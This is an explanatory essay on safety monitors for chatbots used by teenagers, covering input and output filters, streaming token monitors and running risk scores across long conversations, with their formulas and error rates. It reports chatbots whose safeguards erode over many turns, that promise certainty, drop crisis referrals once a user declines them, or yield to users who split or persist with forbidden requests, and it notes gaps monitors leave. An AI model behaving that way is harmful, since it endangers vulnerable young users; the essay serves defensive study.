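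A signal alone doesn't make a conversation high-risk. A teenager may mention last weekend's drinking in passing, or ask about eating disorders out of curiosity. Lompo therefore separately labeled whether the user in each conversation needed urgent support. Without this label, the classifier would have learned to flag a conversation whenever any of the nine signals appeared.

No public dataset fitted this design, so Lompo generated one. In the simplest method, a language model wrote a whole conversation from a description of a teenager aged 13 to 17, a source of stress and a style of slang. In another, two models played the user and the assistant, which let distress emerge gradually. For harder examples, a model acting as a jury scored each conversation for realism, subtlety and whether the signal was present, and sent weak attempts back for revision. Lompo also varied existing conversations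 by translating them, changing the teenager's background, adding a second signal or softening the first. The softened versions matter most for the threshold because they help the classifier distinguish a bad week from an emergency.

The classifier, a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, produces a score for each signal. Acting on the highest score would be simple, but 0.6 for testing the chatbot is much less alarming than 0.6 for suicidal thoughts. Some signals are also more dangerous together, such as self-harm and substance use. Lompo instead used logistic regression, which gives each score its own weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

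risk = σ(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₉p₉ + b)

Here p₁ to p₉ are the nine scores, the w's are their weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two moderate signals can add up to a high risk, but the formula has no term that adds extra risk when two particular signals occur together. Lompo suggests a small neural network as a possible replacement.

In a test on 94 outside conversations, the filter caught 37 of the 42 high-risk ones (88% recall). It also flagged 8 of the other 52, giving 82% precision and a 15% false-positive rate. Lompo reviewed the five misses and judged them all borderline. One came from a teenager who was stressed about starting at a new school and unsure whether to go. Lompo's judgment may be right, but reviewing only the misses can only make recall look better, since some of the 37 successes might have been borderline too.

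### What each side of the conversation reveals

An input filter can recognise a user in danger even if the chatbot's reply contains nothing harmful. It also runs before the model writes anything, so the service can still reroute the message. But it has to predict what the reply will be. A request framed as fiction can look innocent and still lead the model to give dangerous instructions. A frank question about self-harm may deserve a careful answer, which the teenager won't get if the filter blocks the question.

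An output filter can catch dangerous instructions whatever the user asked for, but it works poorly when the harm depends on who is reading. Lee and colleagues found that in some simulated conversations, the Kids Help Phone assistant suggested that users who had disclosed abuse talk to an adult at home. That is sound advice for most unhappy teenagers, but these users could end up confiding in their abuser. When a user wrote in French about wanting to die, the assistant replied in English with general sympathy and did not assess the user's safety. A filter that checks only the reply would find nothing to flag in either case.

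The table shows what one would expect from filters that work properly:

| Exchange | Input filter | Output filter | Guard model that reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl says she wants to die, and the chatbot offers revision tips | Flags | Passes | Flags |
| A boy asks for help with a story, and the reply contains self-harm instructions | Probably passes | Flags | Flags |
| A child describes abuse at home, and the chatbot suggests asking the family for help | Flags if the policy covers abuse | Passes | Flags if the policy covers abuse |

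YouthSafe reads both sides of an exchange, so it suits the third case better than Mila's guardrail does. ROOST plans to build contextual versions of that guardrail, as well as filters for users' messages. A guard model that reads both sides can replace an output filter, but it is a poor substitute for an input filter because it can't flag a problem until the chatbot has finished writing. The service must then either hold back the whole reply until the check is done or let the teenager read it first.

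## Checking a reply while it is being written

A service can use a streaming monitor, a guard model that checks a reply while the chatbot is still writing it and can stop it partway. This lets a teenager start reading before the reply is finished, without leaving it unchecked. However, the monitor must classify a sentence before it is complete, and each token adds another chance of error.

### Delay and exposure

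At 20 tokens a second, a chatbot takes eight seconds to write a 160-token reply, about one long paragraph. If the software shows each word immediately and checks the text only at the end, a teenager may have read nearly all of a harmful reply before the software can withdraw it. Full buffering holds the whole reply back until the check is complete. The teenager then sees nothing harmful, provided the check works, but waits eight seconds for every reply of that length, including harmless ones.

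Buffering by sentence shortens the wait. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects tokens until they form a short sentence or clause, then shows this chunk only after a guard model has approved the reply up to that point. The chatbot writes the next chunk during the check, so the check rarely delays the reply. In a simulation with chunks of about 10 tokens, each check took 36 milliseconds. At speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, the chatbot took longer than that to write a chunk, so only the final check added to the total time. Pausing for each of the 16 checks would have added 576 milliseconds.

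Token-by-token monitoring removes even the wait for the first sentence. The user sees the words as the chatbot writes them, and the text stops when the monitor detects harm. Anything before that point is already on the screen. For the 160-token reply, the options compare like this:

| Method | Wait for the first words | Harmful text that can reach the user |
|---|---|---|
| Show at once, check at the end | Almost none | The whole reply |
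| Hold back the whole reply | About 8 seconds | None, if the check catches it |
| Hold back one sentence at a time | About half a second | Only sentences that passed their check |
| Show at once, check every token | Almost none | Everything up to the token that triggers the stop |

A half-second delay seems acceptable on a minor's account because it keeps rejected sentences off the screen. But the method suits text better than speech, because audio has no punctuation marks to show where to cut it.

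A service can also combine a buffer with token monitoring. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, used a buffer of 40 tokens while the streaming version of their guard model, Qwen3Guard, checked each token. When Qwen3Guard flagged something, the software went back and had the chatbot try again, up to five times. The retries added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 101 if the chatbot reasoned in text before answering. At 20 tokens a second, those waits are about 3.5 and 5 seconds.

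### From hidden state to stopping rule

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each position in the text. This list, called the hidden state, depends on everything up to that point. A chatbot uses the hidden state to predict the next token, while a streaming monitor passes it to a classifier head, a small final layer that turns the numbers into a probability of harm.

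HaloGuard 2.0, an open monitor from the company Astroware AI, is a clear example. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, define its output as

pₜ = pθ(UNSAFE | x, r₁ … rₜ), for t = 1, …, N

Here x is the user's message, r₁ … rₜ are the first t tokens of the reply, and N is the number of tokens in the whole reply. The θ stands for the monitor's parameters, and the vertical bar means "given". So pₜ is the monitor's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. The classifier head computes it as

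pₜ = softmax(Whₜ + b), taking the entry for UNSAFE

The hidden state hₜ consists of 1,024 numbers. W holds two rows of 1,024 weights, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". Multiplying the hidden state by each row and adding up the products gives one score per class, and b adds a constant to each score. Softmax converts the two scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Because each hidden state depends only on earlier text, the monitor can process a new token without starting over.

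A list of probabilities is not yet a decision. HaloGuard stops the reply at token t*, where

t* = min { t : pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ and pₜ ≥ 0.70 }

The monitor stops a reply at the first token that scores at least 0.975, or at the second of two consecutive tokens that both score at least 0.70. If five tokens score 0.05, 0.81, 0.30, 0.74 and 0.88, it stops the reply at the fifth. The 0.81 has no effect because the tokens on either side of it score below 0.70. The higher threshold is meant for short harmful answers, and the lower one for replies that turn harmful gradually.

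Lenin and colleagues considered only rules that can stop a harmful reply of one to three tokens. If a girl asks whether everyone would be better off without her, the worst possible reply is one word long. HaloGuard's multilingual version needs three high scores in a row, so it could never stop that reply. Such short replies are rare in test sets, so this failure has little effect on average scores.

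The monitor also has to keep up with the chatbot. Lenin and colleagues report that monitoring takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one graphics processor monitors 64 replies at once. That figure is each reply's share of the computing time. The actual delay is longer because each step took 23.7 milliseconds and moved all 64 replies forward by one token, so no single reply could pass through the monitor faster than about 42 tokens a second. If the chatbot writes faster than that, either the text waits for the monitor or the monitor falls behind what the user is reading. Better engineering would probably raise the limit.

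HaloGuard is a separate model and has to process the conversation a second time. *PGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, presents a monitor that mostly avoids this by using the hidden states the chatbot has already computed. It leaves the chatbot's parameters alone and adds a small module that combines hidden states from several of the model's layers. The simplest version judges each position separately. Other versions carry a memory from token to token, and one of these uses running averages:

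mₜ = αhₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁

Here mₜ is the memory after token t, hₜ is the hidden state from one layer, and α sets how much the newest token counts. If α is 0.1, the new token contributes a tenth of the memory and the earlier text contributes the rest. The module keeps several averages that fade at different speeds, which helps it follow a risk that builds up over a passage.

On a chatbot model with 122 billion parameters, the PGuard module added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time. An operator can reduce this overhead further by computing a risk score only every few tokens, and can pass flagged content to a separate guard model to check more closely. But PGuard needs access to the chatbot's internals, which a small company that rents its model from OpenAI can't normally get. PGuard's headline result, an average F1 of 0.836 with a 9-billion-parameter model, also comes from judging users'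 messages, so it is weak evidence that PGuard can stop harmful replies.

### How small error rates add up

A filter for finished replies makes one decision per reply. A token monitor makes one per token, and under the simplest rule a single false flag ends a harmless reply. Suppose every token of a harmless reply has a 0.01% chance of a false flag, and that the flags are independent of each other. The chance that the monitor wrongly stops a 500-token reply is then

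1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9%. A monitor that is right about 9,999 out of 10,000 harmless tokens would still ruin one such reply in twenty. At 2,000 tokens the figure is 18%. To get it down to 1% for a 500-token reply, the monitor could make only about one mistake in 50,000 tokens.

In practice, flags at different tokens are not independent, because neighbouring positions share almost all of their text. Whatever causes a false flag at one token will often cause another at the next. The user's message is also part of the input at every position, so an alarming question can raise the score throughout the reply. False flags therefore cluster, and a monitor might interrupt many replies about preventing self-harm but never a homework answer. For a given error rate per token, clustering means that fewer replies are wrongly stopped, but more of them come from conversations in which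 a teenager badly needs an answer.

Bunching also makes the obvious remedy, requiring two flags in a row, less effective. The table shows how often a monitor with the same 0.01% error rate per token would wrongly stop a 500-token reply. In the last column, each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another.

| Stopping rule | Independent flags | Bunched flags |
|---|---|---|
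| One flag | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Two flags in a row | 0.0005% | 1.2% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates false stops when flags are independent, but only halves them when flags are bunched. It is still worth having because it filters out isolated spikes, though it lets one more token appear on the screen. Qwen3Guard's streaming version uses this rule for every flag, and HaloGuard uses it for moderately high scores.

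Checking a reply after every new token can produce many more false alarms than checking it once at the end. In an experiment reported in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on finished replies wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless replies when it checked each one once, after it was finished. When it checked after every new token, it wrongly flagged 36.8%, even though a reply counted as flagged only once ten tokens had looked harmful. The rate rose partly because the classifier had more chances to make a mistake and partly because its training included no unfinished text. The researchers' Streaming Content Monitor, which is the same size but was trained on unfinished text, wrongly flagged 2.3%.

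The Streaming Content Monitor stops a reply once it has flagged k tokens, which need not be consecutive. As Li and colleagues raised k, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They recommend a small k for children's services, where missing a harmful reply is worse than interrupting a harmless one. That is sensible, but at 84% precision about one stop in six was a mistake, in a dataset where 44% of the replies were harmful. Harmful replies are rarer in ordinary chats, so a far larger share of stops there would be mistakes.

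### Teaching a monitor where harm begins

To train a token monitor, developers usually need labels that mark the token at which each harmful reply becomes harmful. Human annotators often disagree about where that is, so developers have looked for ways to generate the labels automatically.

Li and colleagues built a dataset called FineHarm from about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. Software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful words and left the connecting words unmarked. This is crude, because an innocent word such as "kitchen" gets the same label as the dangerous act it appears with. The researchers' training method therefore also used a label for the whole reply, and it penalised the monitor when the two kinds of prediction disagreed. It measured agreement as

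1 − c_reply + c_reply × c_token

where c_reply is the predicted probability that the whole reply is harmful and c_token is the highest score of any single token. If the first is 0.9 and the second only 0.1, agreement is 0.19 and the penalty is large. If both are 0.9, agreement is 0.91.

On average, the finished monitor detected a harmful reply from its first 18%. Harmful replies in FineHarm are about 416 words long, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Stopping the reply there prevents most of the exposure, but that much text can contain the first steps of a set of instructions.

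To find where the harm started, Zhao and colleagues cut each harmful reply after every token and had several language models continue it from there. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token before the cut was a candidate for the start of the harm. Because language models can continue an innocent opening in a harmful way, another model also judged the text before the cut without the continuations. The first token to meet both conditions marked the start of the harm, and every later token also counted as harmful.

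The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored only about two F1 points lower than the version that reads finished replies. In 86% of 813 replies labeled by human annotators, the streaming version raised its first flag in the sentence where the annotators thought the harm began.

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 replies. They found that both Qwen3Guard's streaming version and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop replies before anything unsafe had appeared. This is partly compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, because a flag on the first word of the right sentence is a hit by their measure but is early if the unsafe part comes at the end. Fang and colleagues suspect that monitors trained on token labels react to single keywords.

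Lenin and colleagues found another cause in their own data. Their first training set contained 144,721 harmful replies, and 97.8% of these were harmful from the first token. A monitor could do well on such data by judging the user's message and ignoring the reply. They tested for this with pairs of replies to the same message, one safe and one unsafe, and the monitor handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In a real service, it would cut off a good answer to a frightening question almost as soon as the answer began.

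They corrected this by retraining the monitor on 106,043 new replies. Each safe reply was paired with an unsafe reply to the same message, and the same language model wrote both, so the monitor could not tell them apart by writing style. About half of the unsafe replies began harmlessly, and training gave extra weight to the 16 tokens on either side of the point where they turned harmful. The researchers then averaged the parameters of the original and retrained monitors. Across six test sets, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912 and average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The pairing was essential, since an earlier attempt that only relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points.

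The improvement is probably somewhat smaller on unfamiliar text. Lenin and colleagues chose what to correct partly by studying the monitor's mistakes on the same six test sets, although they kept the test replies out of the training data. HaloGuard still missed 30.1% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest, which includes many attempts to trick chatbots.

NExT-Guard, the monitor that Fang and colleagues built, needs no token labels at all. It starts from a guard model for finished replies and uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers gave each feature a score for how well it separates unsafe from safe texts:

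s = (average activation in unsafe texts − average in safe texts) / (spread in unsafe texts + spread in safe texts)

The spread is the standard deviation, so a feature scores highly if it is reliably more active in unsafe texts. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 highest-scoring features. For each new token, it multiplies each feature's activation by its score s, adds up the results and stops the reply if the total exceeds a threshold.

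NExT-Guard's average F1 on replies was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming monitor trained on token labels, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The whole lead comes from one of the three test sets, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard 63.7. NExT-Guard did worse than Qwen3Guard on BeaverTails and about the same on Aegis 2.0. In the version of SafeRLHF that Lenin and colleagues used, 55.2% of the replies are unsafe, so a monitor that stopped every reply would score about 71, higher than Qwen3Guard did. Qwen3Guard's low score probably reflects a disagreement about what counts as harmful more than a failure to detect harm.

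That problem would be worse with children. The developers tested all these monitors on general harm datasets, not on children's chats. PGuard's evaluation also included real traffic, but its listed test areas don't include minors. Qwen3Guard's policy covers suicide and self-harm but has no category for disordered eating or emotional dependence. Gaps of this kind made general guard models miss so much in the YouthSafe tests.

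### Judging half a sentence

A warning and an instruction can begin with the same words. A sentence that starts "Some people skip meals for days" may go on to describe the damage this does, or it may encourage the reader to try it. No classifier can tell the two versions apart until they diverge. If one reply in a hundred with this opening turns harmful, the correct probability of harm at that point is 1%, and a monitor that stopped them all there would block 99 good replies for each bad one. The monitor has to wait for more words, which is risky unless the software is still holding the text back from the user.

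The best argument for judging whole sentences comes from SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues trained on StreamSafe, a collection of 62,000 full and partial conversations with labels for the text so far. They cut harmful replies most often around the first unsafe sentence, so that the model would see many examples of the change from safe to unsafe text. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. A safe reply counted as wrongly flagged if SentGuard flagged it at any point, so the 7.41% already includes errors that accumulate over the reply.

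The averages hide large differences between test sets. "Caught" in this table means within the first two sentences.

| Guard model | SafeRLHF: caught | SafeRLHF: safe replies flagged | WildGuardTest: caught | WildGuardTest: safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 85.1% | 15.2% | 63.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, for finished replies | 95.0% | 20.2% | 71.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, streaming | 92.0% | 15.3% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
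| SentGuard | 98.3% | 15.2% | 88.7% | 4.5% |

On WildGuardTest, SentGuard caught far more harmful replies than the streaming Qwen3Guard, with almost the same number of false alarms. On SafeRLHF, however, it wrongly flagged about one safe reply in seven. Guard models for finished replies did worst on StreamSafe. Qwen3Guard's version for finished replies flagged 45.4% of safe replies there at some point, compared with 12.6% for its streaming version. StreamSafe is SentGuard's own benchmark and may favor it, but the gap between the two versions of Qwen3Guard doesn't depend on that.

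For the 90.5% figure, Yu and colleagues counted the two sentences from the start of the reply, not from the start of the harm. A monitor can reach that figure only if most harmful replies in the test turn harmful almost immediately, or if it sometimes flags them before they do. But a chatbot talking to an unhappy teenager might write three kind paragraphs before a dangerous sentence. A high score for the first two sentences is little guide to how much harmful text would appear before such a reply is stopped, which is the useful measure.

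*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check to the smallest streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which may flag a word such as "overdose" even in advice on preventing one. When Qwen3Guard flags a token, the second check writes a short prediction of the rest of the reply, reasons about the whole reply and makes its own safety judgement. The software stops the reply only if both checks find it unsafe.

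In tests with GPT-4o on harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share of wrongly blocked replies fell from 28.37% to 7.20%. The questions were chosen to provoke mistakes, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary chats. The second check accounted for nearly all of the improvement, since the rate was 28.71% without it. But it also let through slightly more harm, as attempts to trick the system succeeded 12.51% of the time with the second check and 12.03% without it.

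A prediction can't add information that isn't already in the conversation, so the improvement suggests that the small monitor was using its context poorly and that better monitors could get more from the same context. The second check may write up to 1,024 tokens while the chatbot continues its reply. If the reply isn't buffered, a user could read a good deal of harmful text before the verdict arrives. Wang and colleagues call for tests on real conversations and longer contexts, which their benchmarks don't cover.

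### What the user sees when a reply stops

A token monitor may stop the text in the middle of a word. The monitor only sends a signal, and the service decides whether to leave the fragment on the screen, remove it or continue with a safer reply.

When a filter stops a reply partway through, the simplest option is to leave the unfinished text on the screen, but that text may already contain some of the harmful content. If the filter stopped the reply by mistake, the reader may be left with only part of a good answer. For example, a supportive reply to a suicidal teenager could break off just before the number of a crisis line, and the teenager would not know that a number was coming.

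Withdrawing the text clears the screen, though a quick reader may already have taken a screenshot. Withdrawing harmless text can also hurt the user, because someone who has just confided in a chatbot may well feel rejected when its answer disappears. A short explanation would help, provided it doesn't suggest that the user was wrong to ask.

With sentence buffering, a reply that is cut off at least ends after a complete sentence or clause, and the user never sees the rejected one. The service also has a moment to prepare a replacement before the user notices a gap. Whatever the method, if a false alarm cuts a reply short, the user is more likely to have seen the crisis line's number if the chatbot gave it in the first sentence rather than at the end.

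## Tracking risk across a long conversation

A streaming monitor can cut off a harmful reply within a few words if the reply is harmful when read alone. Conversations can also drift, moving gradually towards harm in steps that each look acceptable. Suppose a fifteen-year-old complains to a chatbot about a friend, and the chatbot sympathises. Thirty messages later, it has agreed that nobody at school understands her, promised that it will always be there and stopped suggesting that she talk to her sister. A filter that checked those replies one at a time would probably pass them all.

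Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem precisely. Let g(tᵢ) be the risk score that a filter gives to exchange i (a user's message and the reply) from that exchange alone, and let τ be the filter's threshold. G is a score that also uses the earlier exchanges, with its own threshold θ. A harmful conversation fits their definition if

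max g(tᵢ) < τ, but max G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

The score for each exchange, g, stays below the filter's threshold, but G, the score that also takes earlier exchanges into account, reaches its own threshold at least once. The definition excludes harm that never shows in the text. If a boy in despair talks only about football, for example, G can't detect his despair any better than g can.

Mishra and colleagues mostly have in mind users who split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts or wear down a chatbot's refusals. A lonely teenager usually isn't trying to get around safeguards, and *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In the study, a language model played 50 psychiatric patients in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The simulated patients began with everyday worries and gradually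 asked for more. The chatbots first crossed a boundary after an average of 9.21 exchanges when the patients followed a fixed plan, and after 4.64 when the patients adapted to each reply.

The most common failure was promising certainty, such as telling a patient that she would definitely be fine. No self-harm filter would flag that. The simulated patients were designed to pressure the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary users get such promises, but a safety test that stopped after two exchanges would have missed many of them.

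### Why the model's own safeguards weaken

The chatbot's model often becomes less safe as a conversation gets longer, even though it works from the whole conversation and so might be expected to notice drift better than a filter does. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

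The likely cause is that the model continues a text that includes its own earlier replies. Once those replies contain a small concession, another concession fits the text better than a sudden refusal. Developers also do most of their safety training on short exchanges, as *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) points out.

Salmani and Lewis tested three open models with 3 to 26 billion parameters. A copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful request, about either medical treatment or weapons. Llama Guard classified 85–100% of the first replies as safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38–61%, and by the 51st it was 15–44%. The simulated user's messages generally became milder meanwhile, so harsher pressure doesn't explain the decline. Earlier concessions that stay in the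 context might explain it, although a mild message can still pursue the same aim indirectly. Few teenagers would press a single forbidden request for 50 messages, so the decline in ordinary chats is presumably much smaller.

Developers can reduce the problem. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen as likely to cause failures. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues) describes the graph behind this claim, which covers 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version remained more stable.

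The 95% is more impressive because the cases were hard. But the graph covers only requests for self-harm instructions, where it is fairly clear what a safe reply looks like, and 40 turns is short for a heavy user. Morrin and colleagues mention a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months, his conversations with ChatGPT had included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

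Newer independent measurements are less reassuring. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The first reply recommended such help in 99.7% of conversations. The number of refusals through which chatbots kept recommending it varied widely, averaging 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

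In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up on referrals sooner. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. However, the Claude models, which rarely repeated the referral, still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing it. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral almost every time, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The scripted user had no stated age. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions and filters of a consumer app, so such apps may do better.

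Pushing back on other subjects has a similar effect. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in most chatbots when a simulated teenager objected to an answer.

A chatbot's replies can also become colder as a conversation goes on. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, was 16% as likely to invite the user to keep talking after seven turns as it was on the first. A filter for harmful content would pass these colder replies too, though a teenager could easily take them as rejection.

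### Keeping a running score

Separate software can keep track of risk without relying on the model. The simplest method is to add up the scores of single messages and let old ones fade. In this illustration, with invented numbers, the running score keeps 80% of its previous value and adds the score of the new turn:

Rₙ = 0.8 × Rₙ₋₁ + xₙ

Here xₙ is the score of turn n and Rₙ is the running score after it. The single-message filter acts when a turn scores above 0.5, and an alarm triggers when the running score rises above 0.7. Every turn scores 0.2.

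| Turn | Score of this turn | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.74 |

No single turn scores near 0.5, but the running score passes 0.7 at the sixth turn. The rule has to add scores across turns, because a running average of 0.2s would stay at 0.2.

Adding up scores also makes the rule unfair to sad people. A boy whose dog has died might describe the last visit to the vet, the empty basket and the quiet house, with each turn scoring 0.2 because it is full of grief. These are the same scores as before, so the rule raises the alarm at the sixth turn, although he is in no danger and talking may be doing him good. At 0.15 per turn, the alarm would come at the thirteenth turn. Any conversation that scores steadily above 0.14 will be flagged if it lasts long enough. *Beyond Simulations* (2026),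 which used a language model to look for suicide risk in real chats with an AI therapist, warned the model that a mistaken flag is jarring and distressing for someone who isn't suicidal.

The fading nearly erases older warning signs. A turn's weight halves about every three turns, and after 20 turns only 1% is left. If a girl writes something that scores 0.45 and then does algebra for 20 turns, her disclosure adds about 0.005 to the running score when she asks a worrying practical question. Keeping 95% of the running score each turn instead of 80% would preserve about a third of the disclosure's weight, but then any steady score above 0.035 would eventually raise the alarm. The alarm can also clear too easily, because one cheerful message with a score of 0 lowers the running score from 0.74 to 0.59. It would help to keep the alarm active for some time after it triggers.

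*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) sorted simulated conversations into four groups by how the chatbot's behaviour developed: some stayed at low risk, some escalated gradually, some escalated soon after the first turn and stayed elevated, and some got worse and then recovered. Escalation was more gradual with simulated users who had depression than with those who had mania or psychosis. A fading sum works best for gradual escalation.

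Mishra and colleagues tried a more elaborate score. It combines how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated and how much the chatbot's refusals have softened. They report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. A plain weighted sum of the three signals reached only about 0.60 on their artificial test conversations. A small trained network reached 0.919 on 972 conversations drawn from human-written collections, but the smallest Qwen3Guard model, given the whole conversation, reached 0.997 on the same set. If an operator can run a good guard model on the whole conversation at every turn, a special score may be unnecessary. These conversations had only three user messages each, so the result may not hold for chats with several hundred.

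They also found that in CoSafe, an older dataset, every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had a single message, so a program that only counted messages would score perfectly. A running sum partly reflects the number of messages, so any test of one needs harmful and harmless conversations of equal length.

### Counting what the chatbot does

The grieving boy's score rose because the software was scoring his sadness. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores the chatbot's replies instead. Its detectors look for eight behaviours, including claiming to have emotions, urging the user to stay because the chatbot needs company, and presenting itself as better than human friends. If the chatbot's replies to the boy show none of the eight, his conversation adds nothing to the count, however sad it is.

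A fast classifier picks out suspicious replies for a language model to judge, as in OpenAI's two-stage check for self-harm. On replies that a person had labelled, the two models together had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76, averaged over the eight behaviours. On WildChat, a collection of real chats, the classifier cut calls to the language model by 97.1%, which makes it realistic to check every reply.

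Akpinar and colleagues stress that one detection proves little. A single "I'd love to hear more" is harmless. In a set of conversations linked to delusions, however, detections clustered within replies and across neighbouring ones far more than they would by chance, so counting them can reveal a pattern. This is one of the few methods that could detect the emotional dependence that message filters miss. It is weakest at recognising claims of emotion, with an F1 between 0.53 and 0.58 for every detector they tried, and they don't specify how many detections should prompt a service to act. It would also miss a girl in danger if her chatbot's replies were harmless, so it can't replace a check on what she writes.

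### GAUGE: reading the words a model might have used

*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents GAUGE, a monitor designed with children in mind. It is meant to detect replies that darken the mood of a conversation without containing a forbidden word. Before picking each token, a chatbot computes probabilities for the possible tokens. GAUGE looks up the probabilities of words in the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a published list of words and the emotions they express. A reply can therefore get a high score because of words that the chatbot nearly used.

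At each step k of the reply, GAUGE records the logarithm of each emotion word's probability in a list rₖ. For a reply of T tokens, it averages these lists:

z = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

It then needs to know which words point to harm. Park and colleagues worked this out from dialogues labelled safe or harmful. They started with a list of weights λ, one per word, and updated it after each dialogue:

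λ ← (1 − β)λ + α × S × ẑ

Here ẑ is z scaled to length 1, and S is +1 for a harmful dialogue and −1 for a safe one. The constant α sets how much each dialogue counts, and β sets how fast earlier ones fade. Words that are more probable in harmful replies end up with higher weights. After this calibration the weights stay fixed, and GAUGE computes the main score for a new reply as

NRS = cos(λ, z)

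GAUGE's negative risk shift (NRS) score is the cosine between a list of word weights and a list based on those words' probabilities in a reply. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In an invented example, "hopeless" has a weight of 0.8 and "calm" has a weight of −0.6. If a reply gives "hopeless" a typical probability of 2% and "calm" 0.1%, the score is about 0.13. If the probabilities are swapped, the score is −0.40. A threshold of 0 would flag only the first, darker reply. GAUGE also computes a second score, absolute risk potential, which measures how unusually high the harmful words' probabilities are. It is meant to catch replies that maintain a dark mood without making it darker.

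The extra cost is small, since the chatbot computes the probabilities anyway. Park and colleagues measured a 2–3% increase in running time with Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. Their main test used DiaSafety, and the best version of GAUGE compared with other methods like this:

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.59 | 0.36 |
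| Safety instructions to the chatbot | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| GAUGE | 0.67 | 0.64 |

GAUGE ranks a harmful reply above a safe one about two times in three, which is better than the alternatives but too unreliable to act on alone. Its F1 of 0.64 is very weak evidence that it works, since HateBERT gets almost the same F1 with a ranking no better than guessing. Flagging every reply would also give an F1 of about 0.63, if about 46% of the test replies were harmful, as the precision of the near-guessing methods suggests.

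On the second dataset, MinorBench, GAUGE missed 6% of 299 cases and Llama Guard 3 missed 97%. But *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) contains only questions that a chatbot for children should refuse, so a monitor that flagged everything would miss none. Some of the questions are about swear words and kissing, which Llama Guard's policy was not meant to cover.

A bigger problem is that neither dataset contains long conversations. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiaSafety, which was built from about 11,000 pairs of a message and a response, most of them from Reddit. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) confirms that each message stands alone. MinorBench consists of single questions. GAUGE scores one reply at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones, so a service would have to feed its scores into something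 like the running sum above. Whether that would detect drift in a child's chat is untested.

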